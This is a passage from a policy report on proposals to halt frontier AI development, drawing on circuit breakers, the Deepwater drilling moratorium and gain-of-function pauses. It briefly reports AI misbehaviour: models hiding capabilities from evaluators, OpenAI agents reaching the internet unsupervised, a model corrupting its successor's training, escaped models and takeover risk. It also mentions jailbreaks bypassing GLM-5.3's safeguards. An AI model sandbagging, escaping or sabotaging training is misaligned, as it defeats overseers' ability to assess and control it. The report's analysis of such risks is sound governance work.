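| 9 | 9:34 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 | 12:56 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market. Prices swung less after trading resumed, and all the S&P 500 stocks were trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The SEC called the effect on price swings inconclusive and found only that the halts did no apparent harm. Prices usually swing most just after the opening and settle down later, with or without a halt, and three of the four halts came so early in the day that there was almost no earlier trading to compare with. The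 SEC's reading seems better, because the working group had members from the exchanges that ran the halts, and its evidence shows that the market calmed down but not why.

China's experience was much worse. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) reports that Chinese regulators introduced a circuit breaker in January 2016 after a turbulent year. A 5 percent fall in an index of 300 large companies would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall would close the market for the day. The index hit both triggers on January 4, the first trading day under the rule, reaching the second only seven minutes after the first halt. It hit both again on January 7, when the whole trading session lasted half an hour, and regulators suspended the rule that day.

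### Does an approaching halt speed up the selling?

The magnet effect is the tendency of an approaching halt to speed up the behaviour that triggers it. Traders who fear they won't be able to sell later sell now, and their selling brings the halt closer. Chen and colleagues built a mathematical model to show how this could happen even in a market with no panic or misinformation.

The model has two groups of investors who trade one stock and disagree about how much it will eventually pay. Without a circuit breaker, the price is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by their wealth. The optimists may borrow to buy more shares, since they can sell some whenever bad news arrives. With a circuit breaker, trading stops for the rest of the day as soon as the price falls below (1 − α)S₀, where S₀ is the price at the start of the day and α is the permitted fall, such as 0.07.

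Optimists who can't sell can't safely hold shares bought with borrowed money, because more bad news could bankrupt them. So when the circuit breaker closes the market, the price has to drop to what the pessimists think the stock is worth. If the optimists value it at 100 and own four-fifths of the wealth, and the pessimists value it at 90, the ordinary price would be about 98 and would have to fall to 90 at the closure. If the two groups were equally rich, the ordinary price would be about 95, and the drop would be smaller. Oddly, the model implies that a circuit breaker is more disruptive when pessimists hold less of the wealth.

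The optimists foresee this and start cutting their borrowing as the price nears the trigger. Their sales push the price down and make it swing more, and both effects raise the chance of a closure. When the price is far above the trigger, the circuit breaker barely changes the chance of reaching it. This effect generally grows as the price falls, then vanishes very close to the trigger, where the price is nearly certain to reach it with or without a circuit breaker.

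Past prices will therefore understate how often a new halt occurs, because they come from a market without the rule. Regulators could reasonably miss this if they choose a trigger by counting how often prices fell that far in the past.

The 2017 model leaves out most of the problems that a halt is supposed to fix, so it is better suited to finding costs than benefits. The later version, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), concludes that a halt can leave investors better or worse off overall, depending on whether they trade mainly to share risk or to speculate irrationally. The market in the 2017 model also stays closed until the end of the day, so it is closer to China's 7 percent rule than to a 15-minute break.

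Evidence from actual trading is ambiguous. The team used S&P 500 futures data from 2013 to 2020 to measure how far the market was from the nearest trigger at each moment. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports that as the distance shrank, price swings and trading volume rose, sharp falls became more likely, and volatility rose faster near the trigger. These results fit the model, but a market that has just fallen 6 percent is likely to be unsettled anyway, and it is hard to separate fear of the halt from fear of whatever caused the fall. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy thought that prices in March 2020 had also seemed to accelerate towards the trigger, but cautioned that it was hard to know what would have happened without a circuit breaker.

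Other researchers found no magnet effect that month. The working group pointed out that the index fell 6.07 percent on March 11 without reaching the first trigger, and that it kept falling after each of the four halts but stopped short of the second trigger at 13 percent. This evidence is thin, with one near miss at the first trigger and a handful at the second. WFE, the exchanges' trade body, used detailed trading records and found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts rather than rush to sell. Its members run circuit breakers, so it has an interest in the result, but its test is more direct than the working group's. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, which also covers March 2020, reports that price swings increased immediately after reopening but that buyers returned to the stocks that had fallen most.

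Traders may have a strong reason to rush when a fairly common fall can close the market for the rest of the day, but little reason when only an unusually large fall triggers a halt and the halt lasts 15 minutes. This would explain most of these results. In Vereckey's account, Hui Chen of MIT recommends setting triggers in proportion to a market's normal swings, which in China were already large. If the same holds for AI, a halt of several months would tempt developers to rush far more than a halt of a few days.

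### Coordinated pausing, step by step

*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 proposal by Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a five-step scheme for an automatic halt for AI. Developers would pause whenever, and only when, a test revealed a sufficiently dangerous ability. The open letter of spring 2023 had instead asked for a single pause, starting immediately.

1. Developers or outside testers examine every frontier model for dangerous abilities, such as discovering software vulnerabilities or designing biological weapons.
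2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing or releasing similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models already in use and holds back related research from publication.
3. The other developers learn of the failure, either directly, from a public announcement or through a third party. They stop the same kinds of work on their own similar models.
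4. The developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed, and tries to make it safer and to control how people can use it. An outside body should probably oversee this.
5. Work resumes once the developer meets a safety threshold. This could involve harder and more varied tests than the ones the model failed.

The second step would prevent anyone who joined from openly releasing frontier models. The fifth step differs most from a circuit breaker, because exchanges reopen after 15 minutes even if nothing has improved, whereas this pause would last until somebody judged the problem solved.

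Alaga and Schuett proposed four ways to put the scheme into practice. Developers could pause voluntarily, under public pressure. They could sign a contract with one another, though this risks breaking antitrust law. They could all hire the same auditor, who would test every company's models and tell the other companies when a model failed. Or a law could require the tests and the pause, with a regulator deciding when work may resume. Alaga and Schuett thought the shared auditor offered the best balance between what would help and what companies might accept, but they also thought governments should eventually make pausing compulsory.

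The scheme has no equivalent of the 7 percent fall that halts stock trading. Alaga and Schuett did not say what result would count as failing, and they called this one of the most important and most difficult parts of the design. A high threshold would keep pauses rare, as they should be given how intrusive they are, but it would also let through more of the dangerous models the scheme is meant to catch. They also left open how to decide which models are "similar" enough to stop. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93 percent agreed that laboratories should pause on detecting sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but people who agree on that may still disagree about what "sufficiently" means.

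Companies could also abuse the scheme. The leading developer might report a false alarm to delay its competitors, or a company that had fallen behind might want a pause to catch up. Alaga and Schuett suggested open testing and protection for whistleblowers, reasoning that faking a result would require too many people to keep quiet. They also worried that developers would accumulate improvements during a pause and apply them all at once when it ended, causing a sudden leap in ability.

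Alaga and Schuett do not discuss the magnet effect, but their third step seems likely to produce one. If one company's failed test stops everybody, each company has a reason to complete its most valuable training run before a rival fails. Rumours that a competitor's model was doing alarmingly well in testing would make the others hurry. The effect would depend heavily on the delay between a failed test and its announcement, and on whether companies may finish runs they've already started.

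### What companies have promised

A developer can also commit to stopping, without waiting for its rivals. After an international summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they intend to manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve for the organisation SaferAI, using 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

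The standard they applied includes its own halt. A company should state in advance that if a model reaches a certain level of risk, the company's protections must reach a matching level. If they can't, the company should pause development or release until they can. The trigger is the gap between risk and protections, so a very capable model need not cause a halt if the company can contain it. That seems more sensible than a limit on capability alone, but it requires measuring both risk and protections, while a circuit breaker needs only one measurement.

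The companies fell far short of this standard. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. On major steps such as pausing development, most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and it was unclear who would make the final decision. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many relied on words such as "severe" without defining them in measurable terms. Policies worded this way lack the measurable trigger and automatic halt of a stock market circuit breaker.

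Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which could allow all of them to lower their standards together. Some companies had weakened commitments in later versions without a clear explanation. But a company that adopted the best practices already in use among the twelve would have scored 54 percent, so companies could improve a good deal without inventing anything new.

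These scores measure written promises, not conduct, and a company might act more or less responsibly than its framework suggests. The scoring also involves judgment, and AI companies have had far less time than airlines to develop their procedures. But vagueness matters more in a promise to pause than in most others, because the company will have to decide whether to pause when stopping is most expensive.

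California's law may discourage developers from making precise commitments. The state can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, so a company that promises to stop at a stated level takes on a legal risk that a company with a vaguer promise avoids. A legislature that wanted firm triggers would probably have to write them itself or require developers to adopt them.

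Anthropic's June 2026 statement on slowing down and OpenAI's pauses that year left the companies a similar amount of discretion.

### Halts built into the hardware

Some researchers would rather not depend on companies to stop when they should. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would make very large training runs technically difficult as well as illegal. One author belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause.

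They chose the amount of computation as the trigger because officials can count it, and because a limit on it can stop a training run before a dangerous model exists. They think tests of dangerous abilities are unsuitable as the main trigger, since a test can look only for dangers that somebody has thought of. But they would use broader tests of ability to update the limit, lowering it if developers matched an earlier model's performance with less computation. This addresses the problem that made the early circuit breakers obsolete. Their 250-point trigger became too sensitive as share prices rose, whereas a fixed limit on computation would become too lax as better training methods got more from the same amount.

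Hardware could enforce the limit in several ways. Chips or clusters of chips could shut down when a run exceeded a set number of operations. Manufacturers could build chips that exchange data at high speed only within a small fixed group, so that nobody could combine thousands of them for one run. With offline licensing, a chip would stop working after a while unless its owner obtained a new licence for it.

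Under offline licensing, a developer would have to stop when its licences ran out unless officials renewed them. Merger rules work the other way, letting a company close its deal if the regulator stays silent. Requiring renewal would answer the complaint that officials hesitate to act, but a government shutdown, a lost key or a political quarrel could then turn off computers that were doing nothing dangerous.

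Most of this hardware does not exist yet. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates the readiness of each measure that a halt might need. It gives a high rating to inspecting data centres, tracking chip shipments and imposing controls on a data centre as a whole, and a low rating, meaning that not even working prototypes exist, to controls built into chips and to chips that report their own location. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to stop AI development. They describe the ratings as preliminary, but since they favour a halt, they have little reason to understate what the technology can do.

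For now, a law could make the duty to stop automatic, but a government would have to decide to send inspectors to data centres to enforce it. Building the controls into new chips would also leave existing chips without them. Barnett and colleagues cited a forecast that the world's supply of AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years, so each year of delay would add many more chips without controls.

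They also describe a cruder option, stopping production of advanced AI chips. Only a few dozen factories can make them, and rival countries could check that a factory had shut down from satellite images or its electricity use. This is probably the easiest hardware halt to verify, but it would be slow to take effect because developers could keep training on chips they already owned.

### A price and a test

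Circuit breakers work partly because nobody disputes whether the S&P 500 has fallen 7 percent. A firm with no part in the trading recalculates the index every second from the public share prices of 500 companies, at three separate data centres. The working group still worried that the index had no fully independent backup.

A test of an AI model has none of these qualities. A developer might run one every few months, usually in private, and another team could get a different result by prompting the model more skilfully. The developer knows the consequences of failure, and Alaga and Schuett expected some developers to train models to pass. Testers can respond by keeping their questions secret and changing them often, but secrecy makes it harder for a company to challenge a result or for the public to check it. Stelling and colleagues mention that the model itself might also hide what it can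 do, which a stock index cannot. Developers also keep changing their models. Alaga and Schuett noted that the version of GPT-4 that outside testers examined was not the one OpenAI released.

These problems would bring back the discretion that an automatic halt is supposed to remove. Somebody would have to decide whether a borderline result was a failure and whether the test was fair. An evaluator who worked for the developer, or depended on it for contracts, might hesitate for much the same reasons a politician would. Computation is more like a share price, because it gives a single number that is hard to dispute once inspectors can see the machines, but it is a weaker measure of danger than test results. Price is also an indirect measure, and Chen told Vereckey that regulators should look for direct signs that a market has stopped functioning instead of relying on price alone. Chen saw no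 obvious signs of such a failure in March 2020 and thought the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

False alarms would also do far more harm in AI. A needless circuit breaker halt loses investors 15 minutes, so exchanges can tolerate a rough trigger, and American regulators could set theirs both too low and too high before settling on the present levels. A needless three-month halt in AI development could cost developers billions of dollars, and after one or two of them legislators might drop the rule as quickly as China dropped its circuit breaker. Frontier models improve with almost every release, so a threshold set just above today's best model would trip almost immediately. An automatic AI halt would be easier to defend if it were short and gave officials time to examine the model before deciding whether to order a longer one.

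AI developers could copy the exchanges' preparations without first agreeing on a trigger. Exchanges and trading firms had practised halting and reopening before 2020. Under the permanent rule, designated firms must take part in a test at least once a year. Exchanges must send the SEC a report within six months of any halt, and review the rule after any fall of more than 5 percent, even if trading never stopped. An equivalent AI rule would require developers to show an inspector that they can stop a large training run and restart it safely, and to report on tests that a model only narrowly passed.

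## Halts that last until new rules are ready

Circuit breakers and strike injunctions end on schedule, even if the underlying problem remains unsolved. Supporters of a moratorium think a fixed period is wrong for AI because safety problems can't be reliably solved by a set date. They would keep the halt in place until specific work was finished, such as writing rules or learning how to control the technology. Town councils similarly stop new building while they redraw a zoning plan, but they have a fair idea of how long that will take.

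### The argument for having no end date

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call for a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI. Governments would first deal with any immediate danger, such as a model that had escaped its developer. They would then impose a pause of months to years, and use it to prepare a moratorium that might last for decades. The moratorium could end once humanity had "justified confidence" that further development would not cause a catastrophe. Barnett and Scher accept that governments don't want a Halt yet, and mainly ask for an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and monitoring that would let governments impose one if they changed their minds.

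Proponents of these halts leave out an end date because they can't list the work that has to come first. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Training sets billions of numbers inside a model, and nobody knows how to read the model's goals from them. Barnett and Scher write that the field has not yet identified all the technical problems and lacks even a theoretical roadmap for solving the known ones. Without that knowledge, a legislature could only guess how many months a halt should last.

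Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) turn the idea into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. But it might not be enough, and governments that have prepared for a long halt can still end it early. Extending a short one is harder, because everyone would have to agree again just as companies were getting ready to restart.

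A short pause might be enough if AI could do the alignment research, as some developers hope. Scher and colleagues argue that early systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous to build and harder to trust with the research.

The strength of this argument depends on the size of the danger. Scher and colleagues say many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 percent, which they consider far too high to accept. Decades of delay look much less reasonable to someone who thinks the chance is one in ten thousand. The draft also has large drawbacks, several of which Scher and colleagues list themselves. The world would give up useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and governments would gain surveillance powers they could abuse.

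A long halt also has to restrict more than a short one. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, and require approval for runs above 10²². But each year, better methods have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third of what it was the year before. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and the ban would no longer prevent it. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips, and provides for interviews with researchers to check compliance. A 90-day pause could leave research unrestricted, since little would change in that time.

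The draft is vague about how the halt would end. Possible conditions include a multi-year record of solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under global monitoring. Scher and colleagues call the exact details open to debate. The treaty would have no end date, but a conference would review it every three years. Amendments would need the consensus of a council that starts with only the United States and China, so either could block one. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to hand over or permanently disable its large clusters of AI chips and its chipmaking equipment.

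### A pause until a regulator exists

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, sets an easier condition. The bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a pause on developing advanced AI that would last until a new federal regulator was "up and running" and had written rules and a process for reviewing models. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, according to Fortune's *It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026). People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty".

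Unlike the Halt, which lasts until scientists solve alignment, this pause lasts until officials set up a department and publish rules. Governments know how to do both. The permanent ban is meant to deal with the dangers that the rules can't.

Sanders and Casar argue partly from the companies' own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised to stop or pause development if a model became too capable for their safeguards, and accuses them of taking no meaningful steps to keep that promise. This is a little unfair to OpenAI, which had paused some of its training in August. The office has stronger evidence in a July incident, when more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of messages. OpenAI took nearly two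 weeks to notice. If a developer can miss something like that, its promise to stop when a model becomes dangerous isn't worth much, so it makes sense to stop first and write the rules while no stronger models are arriving.

The definition of superintelligence may be too broad. It includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read literally, the definition might cover models already on sale, which the new department would then have to destroy.

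The summary also gives no deadline for creating the department or finishing the rules. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving the department's jobs unfilled, and one who liked it could end the pause in a month with a thin set of rules. An earlier Sanders bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), depends even more on other people's cooperation, because it would stop construction of new data centers until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. Congress has so far failed to agree on AI regulation, and the moratorium could last for years if that continued.

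### A pause as a stopgap

The AI Futures Project would also start with a full pause, but only until companies could resume training under lasting limits. It offers four options for the United States, and would generally start with the simplest and work towards the more demanding ones, choosing either the second or the third.

1. **Pause.** Companies stop improving their frontier models. The government could order this with almost no preparation.
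2. **Fixed shares of computing power.** Perhaps 70 percent must serve outside customers and 25 percent must go to safety research, which leaves about 5 percent for making models more capable.
3. **Older models for AI research.** A company must wait, perhaps nine months, before using a newly trained model to help with AI research.
4. **A limit on risk.** Outside assessors, with the same access as employees, estimate how likely each company is to cause a catastrophe, and the law sets a maximum.

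Under the second option, companies would have to publish their safety research, including most of the code. Auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety work, because a company that used the 25 percent to make its models more capable would be paying for research that its rivals could read.

The group thinks the fourth option would be best if officials could run it well. Fixed shares provide most of their extra time while models are still fairly weak, but time is worth more later, when models are close to replacing human researchers. A limit on risk would also reward companies for fixing specific problems. If a company caught its model trying to corrupt the training of the next one, it could reduce its risk by withdrawing the model, whereas a general slowdown would leave the model in use. However, risk estimates depend on judgment, so companies would lobby the assessors, and a hostile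 government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked.

In its example, the group supposes that a full-speed race carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could cut this to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. It would then allow each of three leading companies to run a risk of roughly 1 percent a month. Over 18 months, the combined chance would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42 percent.

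These numbers are illustrative, but they are startling beside the 10 percent that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable. The two groups have fairly similar views of how dangerous AI is. The AI Futures Project is asking what one country could achieve alone, and estimates that China would catch up about a year after an American halt. It would prefer an international deal, and Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* describes the project's plan for a verified slowdown, agreed between the major powers, that would delay superintelligence until 2040.

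The group also recommends testing mild versions of the limits now and arranging access for auditors in advance. That would shorten any later pause, since officials would need less time to prepare what comes after it. Under Sanders's bill, this work would happen while the industry is stopped.

### The deepwater drilling moratorium

*Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Senator Mark Warner on why Congress is so slow: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." For offshore drilling, such a moment came on April 20, 2010, when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and starting a huge oil leak. On May 28, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended deepwater drilling for six months. The order stopped work on 33 already permitted wells and barred new ones in more than 500 feet of water, but wells already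 producing oil could continue.

Salazar could suspend drilling under existing law. The Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act requires the department to provide for suspensions when drilling threatens "serious, irreparable, or immediate harm" to life, property or the environment. A regulation also allowed suspensions while companies installed safety equipment.

Hornbeck Offshore Services, which runs supply boats for the rigs, sued on June 7, and other service companies soon joined. On June 22 Martin Feldman, a federal judge in New Orleans, blocked the moratorium. In *Order and Reasons*, Feldman (2010) found that the department's safety report had not justified the halt or explained how long the recommended safety measures would take to put in place. The report therefore did not connect the six-month length to the time needed for that work. The department also claimed in the report that seven outside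 experts had reviewed its recommendations. Five of them, along with three other experts, said publicly that they opposed a blanket moratorium. The draft they had seen proposed a narrower one, covering only exploratory wells in more than 1,000 feet of water. According to ELR's legal digest, *Hornbeck Offshore Servs. v. Salazar* (2010), the court also saw no sign that Salazar had considered alternatives.

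On July 12 Salazar replaced the first order with one that gave a longer explanation. The new order defined the halted rigs by their type of blowout preventer, the set of valves that seals a well in an emergency, instead of by water depth. It still stopped much the same drilling, until November 30 at the latest. The Fifth Circuit, the regional appeals court, then declined to rule on Feldman's injunction because Salazar had withdrawn the order it blocked.

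Feldman held the department in contempt and awarded Hornbeck $530,000 in fees and costs, but a divided appeals panel reversed both decisions, according to Courthouse News. Baker Donelson's *Department of Interior Choreographs a Creative and Strategic Ballet Through the Moratorium*, a law firm's commentary, says the majority treated the second order as a successful "end-run" around the injunction. The department had lost in court but kept its halt by explaining it better, after a few weeks of confusion.

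Salazar lifted the moratorium on October 12, seven weeks early. By then BP had sealed the well, and the department had announced two new rules. One tightened the standards for well design, cementing and blowout preventers, and the other required every operator to have a formal system for managing safety. The department could prepare both in four and a half months largely because engineers already knew most of what a safer well needed. The experts who objected to the moratorium had agreed with the report's safety recommendations.

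Some of the work was finished only after the halt officially ended in October 2010. The presidential commission investigating the disaster did not report until January 2011, and a fuller rule on blowout preventers took until 2016. Drilling did not restart right away either, because companies first had to show that they could contain a deepwater blowout. The department did not approve the first new well of the kind it had halted until the end of February 2011, more than four months after the official end date.

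Forecasts of job losses turned out to be too high. In July 2010 the department expected the moratorium to eliminate about 23,000 jobs. By September a federal review had reduced the estimate to between 8,000 and 12,000, partly because rig owners were keeping most of their crews. The economist Joseph Aldy later compared employment along the coast before and after the spill, and found that Louisiana's oil-producing parishes had gained jobs on balance. But BP was paying tens of thousands of people to clean up the oil, and Aldy's method could not separate the effect of that hiring from the effect of the moratorium, so his finding doesn't show that the moratorium was harmless. An AI pause would create no clean-up jobs for the people it idled, although companies might keep their researchers if, like the rig owners, they expected to need them again within months.

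### Gain-of-function research

In 2014 the White House started a moratorium with no end date. That summer, federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and someone had found forgotten vials of smallpox on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). On October 17 the government stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better at spreading between mammals through the air. It asked scientists who already had grants for such work to stop voluntarily. The moratorium would last until the government adopted a policy on this research.

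Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, said that the pause halted 21 projects. An agency could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The NIH exempted ten of the 21, five on influenza and five on MERS, and these resumed before the policy was ready. For AI, exemptions would be useful for safety research or for fixing a dangerous flaw, but a developer could describe much ordinary work in those terms.

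The policy took more than three years. A consulting firm wrote a risk-benefit study of more than 1,000 pages, an advisory board made its recommendations in May 2016, and the White House issued guidance in January 2017. In December 2017 the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing risky proposals before funding them, and the NIH lifted the pause the same day. The government finished the work it had promised, but the result was weak. Only a handful of projects went through the new review over the next five years. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the procedure for leaving unclear when an experiment was "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more dangerous pathogen, which was the criterion for requiring a review.

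A stricter policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research at least until they had done so. This order covered far more than three viruses. The NIH asked grant holders to report work that might qualify and suspended dozens of projects that summer. The 120 days ran out in early September with no new policy, but the suspension remained in force because it was to last at least until the policy was replaced.

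Both pauses stopped only public funding, so a privately funded laboratory could legally carry on. The 2025 order separately directed officials to plan controls on research the government doesn't fund. The government can attach conditions to its own grants much more easily than it can stop a company from spending its own money, and companies pay for most frontier AI development. Withdrawing federal grants would barely slow them, so an AI moratorium would need the kind of direct legal power Salazar used in the Gulf.

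The rules that an AI halt would wait for also look more like those for virus research than those for drilling. Interior officials could write drilling rules quickly because the engineering was mostly settled. Biologists disagreed about how dangerous the virus experiments were and whether they were useful at all, and AI researchers have similar disagreements about their own field.

### How to end a halt

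In both completed moratoria, officials could lift the halt after publishing new rules. That condition is easy to check but only loosely related to danger, as the unclear wording of the 2017 procedure shows. To examine the alternatives, Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that both specified what success would look like and ended when the parties achieved it. Most of the treaties' exit clauses deal with a country that wants to leave early.

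Finke rates possible release conditions on four qualities: whether they track the real danger, whether outsiders can tell when they are met, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether earlier treaties have used them successfully.

| Release condition | Tracks the danger | Easy to verify | Leaves governments free | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
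| None stated | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI incidents for a time | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Finke rates a fixed date low for tracking the danger, partly because developers who expect a halt to expire would spend the last months preparing to speed up. The medium rating for an absence of incidents seems too high. Finke admits that a quiet period under restrictions is weak evidence of what would happen without them, and that someone who wanted the halt to continue could cause an incident on purpose.

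Progress on safety comes closest to what people want from a pause, but it is hard to define in a statute. A law might, for example, require a model that resists all attempts to make it produce harmful output. In a case Finke describes, paid testers attacked a system for a total of 3,000 hours, and none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When its makers opened it to the public, several people managed all ten within five days. A statute that relied on the first test would have ended the halt because of a result that the public test soon overturned.

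Finke proposes that countries limit AI training for five years and, at the start, create an organisation to work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI systems that escape control. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could withdraw with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice.

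Under Finke's proposal, if the countries could not agree on conditions within five years, they could extend the agreement for two more or let it end. An extension would itself need agreement, so a complete deadlock would presumably end the limits, even if nobody had shown that ending them was safe. This gives anyone who wants the limits lifted a reason to delay agreement. The gain-of-function pauses instead continued while the policy was unfinished. That protects the public better if the danger is real, but it gives anyone who wants the halt to last a reason to delay the policy.

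## The case against a mandated halt

Most serious opponents of a mandated halt accept that AI could become dangerous. They think a halt would prevent a lot of useful work and add little safety, because developers outside its reach would carry on.

Many of their arguments appeared soon after the open letter of March 2023, in Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, and some of them have aged badly. Brookings, a Washington think tank, expected violations to be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower, since anyone could get data and computing power. Frontier training now takes data centres that few companies can afford, and the Institute for Progress, which is itself wary of a slowdown, thinks the government may already be able to enforce limits at home through the threat of legal action. Brookings also asked how a law could define a system's size,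 and the FRONTIER Act has since answered with a number of operations. (It raised constitutional doubts as well.)

The "What Next?" objection to a six-month halt has held up. As the halt neared its end, some people would want to extend it, others to lift it and others to replace it, and companies would be unable to plan their hiring or research until the dispute was settled. More than three years after the objection was raised, there is still no agreed condition for ending a halt.

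### What delay costs

The simplest objection is that a halt would delay the benefits of better AI. Brookings listed drug development, diagnosis and weather forecasting among these benefits, and thought delays would be especially harmful in education and legal services. Suppose a future model would lead to a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year. If a halt delayed that treatment by 80 days, about 22,000 people would die whom it could have saved. Nobody could identify them, so officials would hear much less about them than about the victims of an AI disaster.

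This overstates the likely harm from a short halt. A new drug spends years in human trials, so an 80-day gap in model training may not change when it reaches patients. Scientists would also keep the models they have. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They use the language models to read the literature, write and code, and would continue to do so during a halt.

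The objection is much stronger against a moratorium that might last decades. It is also a problem for people who want a halt because they expect AI to improve very quickly. If they are right, each month of delay gives up more medicine and science than it would if progress were slow. They can still favour a halt, but they have to believe that the danger outweighs a large benefit.

A halt would also hurt security work, and opponents can point to a recent example. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and gave it only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that those defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later the Chinese company Zhipu had GLM-5.3, an open-weight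 model with strong cyberattack abilities of its own. In simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in making a rival look reckless, but Epoch AI found something similar. Bogaart and colleagues report that in Epoch AI's controlled test, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. If a US halt had prevented Mythos Preview, defenders would have lost those five months, while attackers might have got GLM-5.3 anyway. The latter depends on whether Zhipu could have built it without American models to learn from, which is disputed.

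Idle machines are another cost of a halt. The Institute for Progress reports that leading AI companies now use more computing power to develop their next models than to serve customers, so a full pause would free up more than half of their capacity at once. The AI Futures Project would let companies sell that capacity as inference, but under its strictest rule they would have to leave unsold capacity idle. Prices might fall suddenly for customers, but the companies would still have to pay for the chips, which lose value as newer ones arrive, and they might struggle to find enough buyers in a few weeks. The cost would not be trivial, though forecasts of the damage deserve some caution because forecasts of job losses from the drilling moratorium turned out too high.

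### Officials with favourites

A government with the power to stop AI development could use it against particular companies. The Institute for Progress wants policymakers to avoid any regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few firms. Opponents who worry about an administration with a grudge can point to Anthropic, which had already been through the "supply chain risk" dispute when the government restricted Fable 5 under an unpublished order.

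The AI Futures Project replies that this depends on the type of limit. If every frontier company must devote the same share of its computing power to customers, officials can't easily single one out. A company could still bribe an official to overlook a violation, but the violation would be fairly clear-cut, which would make it easier to expose than a biased judgment about risk.

There is good reason to prefer simple rules, but a rule can apply equally to every company and still hurt some more than others. Requiring companies to use 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers might be tolerable for one with a popular product, but it would cripple a laboratory that had nothing to sell yet. Officials would also choose when a pause began, and a general pause that started a week before one company's big launch would look neutral on paper but delay that launch.

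### How far behind the followers are

Brookings considered it obvious that a US moratorium would have no force abroad and would put the country at a disadvantage. The size of that disadvantage depends on how far ahead American developers are.

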